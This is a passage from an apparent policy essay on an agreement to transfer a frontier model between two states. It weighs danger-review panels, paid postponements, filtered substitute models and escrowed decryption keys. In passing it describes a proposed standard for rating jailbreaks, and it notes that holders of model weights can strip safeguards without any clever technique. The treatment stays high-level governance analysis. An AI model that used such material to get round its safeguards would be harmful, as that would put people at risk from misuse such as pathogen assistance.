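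The panel would need a standard for deciding how serious a danger is. Anthropic has proposed one for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It scores how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so the panel should check the companies' thresholds before adopting them. The last score also matters less for weights, since B can remove the safeguards without a clever technique.

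The comparison with existing tools is the most useful part. The panel should ask what M1 would let B's people do that they can't already do with a model they have or can download. The Amazon finding would probably not have justified a stop under that test, because an open-weight model could reproduce it.

The rule for a missed deadline matters as much as the panel's membership. If the panel misses its deadline, the release can either go ahead, which favors B, or stop, which favors A. Whichever side the rule favors gains by delaying the panel, perhaps by refusing visas to its experts or persuading a member to resign. Release is the better default because A has the model, the test results and the people who know the model best, so A should have to persuade the panel. The panel should also give no weight to evidence it isn't allowed to see. This would sometimes put A at a real disadvantage,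 because its best evidence might come from spies.

A stop should also expire after six months, so that one mistaken ruling doesn't keep M1 from B permanently. To renew it, A would have to bring the case again, including anything that had changed.

Either side could still bribe or threaten the members. Few people understand frontier models and have never worked for a company in A or B, so truly neutral members may also be hard to find.

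### One paid postponement

A could instead have the right to postpone a release once, by three months, for a fee. Nobody would have to judge the danger, and A could keep its evidence secret.

Suppose A would gain $6 billion from keeping M1 for three more months, and the fee is $10 billion. A would pay only if it expected the delay to prevent more than $4 billion of harm, so it wouldn't profit from inventing a danger. But the two states set the fee in month 0, and if A's gain had doubled to $12 billion by month 18, A would pay the fee even if there were no danger. B would then get $10 billion and receive M1 in month 21, which is a much smaller loss than never receiving it.

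The limit on postponements has to apply to the whole series of models. If A could postpone every model once, it might just pay the fee each time and turn an 18-month lag into a 21-month one. An outside party should also hold the fee from the start, for the same reasons it should hold a forfeit.

B could abuse this arrangement by frightening A. If B let A's spies overhear a plan to misuse M1, or was visibly careless with its computer security, A might pay $10 billion for a delay. Sending the fee to an international fund would remove that incentive, but B would then receive nothing for waiting three months.

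Three months is enough only for a danger that people can address quickly. If M1 can still help a beginner make a pathogen in month 21, A will only have postponed the problem.

### A substitute model

If the danger is lasting, B could receive a different model instead of M1. A's company might train a version of M1 on data without the dangerous biology, which should be harder to undo than training the finished model to refuse. Or A might deliver M2 early, if M2 lacked the dangerous ability.

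A could use a danger as an excuse to hand over a worse model, which is one of the six ways to renege. The agreement could require the substitute to do about as well as M1 on private tests outside the dangerous field. B could abuse that requirement by rejecting every substitute as inferior and claiming a forfeit, so the panel would have to judge the tests too.

Depositing the filtered version alongside M1 in month 0, with a separate key, would be safer. The panel would then choose between two files that B already held in encrypted form, so A could not use a stop to leave B with nothing. Training the second version might be expensive, and A's company would have to guess in month 0 which knowledge would turn out to be dangerous. Biology is a fairly easy guess, but hacking ability would be much harder to separate from the programming ability that B wants.

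Hosted access to M1 would let A keep its classifiers running and watch for misuse, but it would be a poor substitute because A's government could cut B off in 90 minutes.

These remedies work better together than alone. When A's testers discover the pathogen problem in month 15, A first asks B to accept the filtered version. If B denies the danger, the panel has until month 16 to rule. If the panel agrees with A, the custodians send B the key to the filtered version in month 18 and withhold the key to M1. If the panel disagrees, B gets M1 on time. If A had discovered the problem only two weeks before the release, it could have paid for a three-month delay so that the panel could hear the case. A's export office might write to the custodians even after losing before the panel, so the custodians still have to be people A cannot easily punish.
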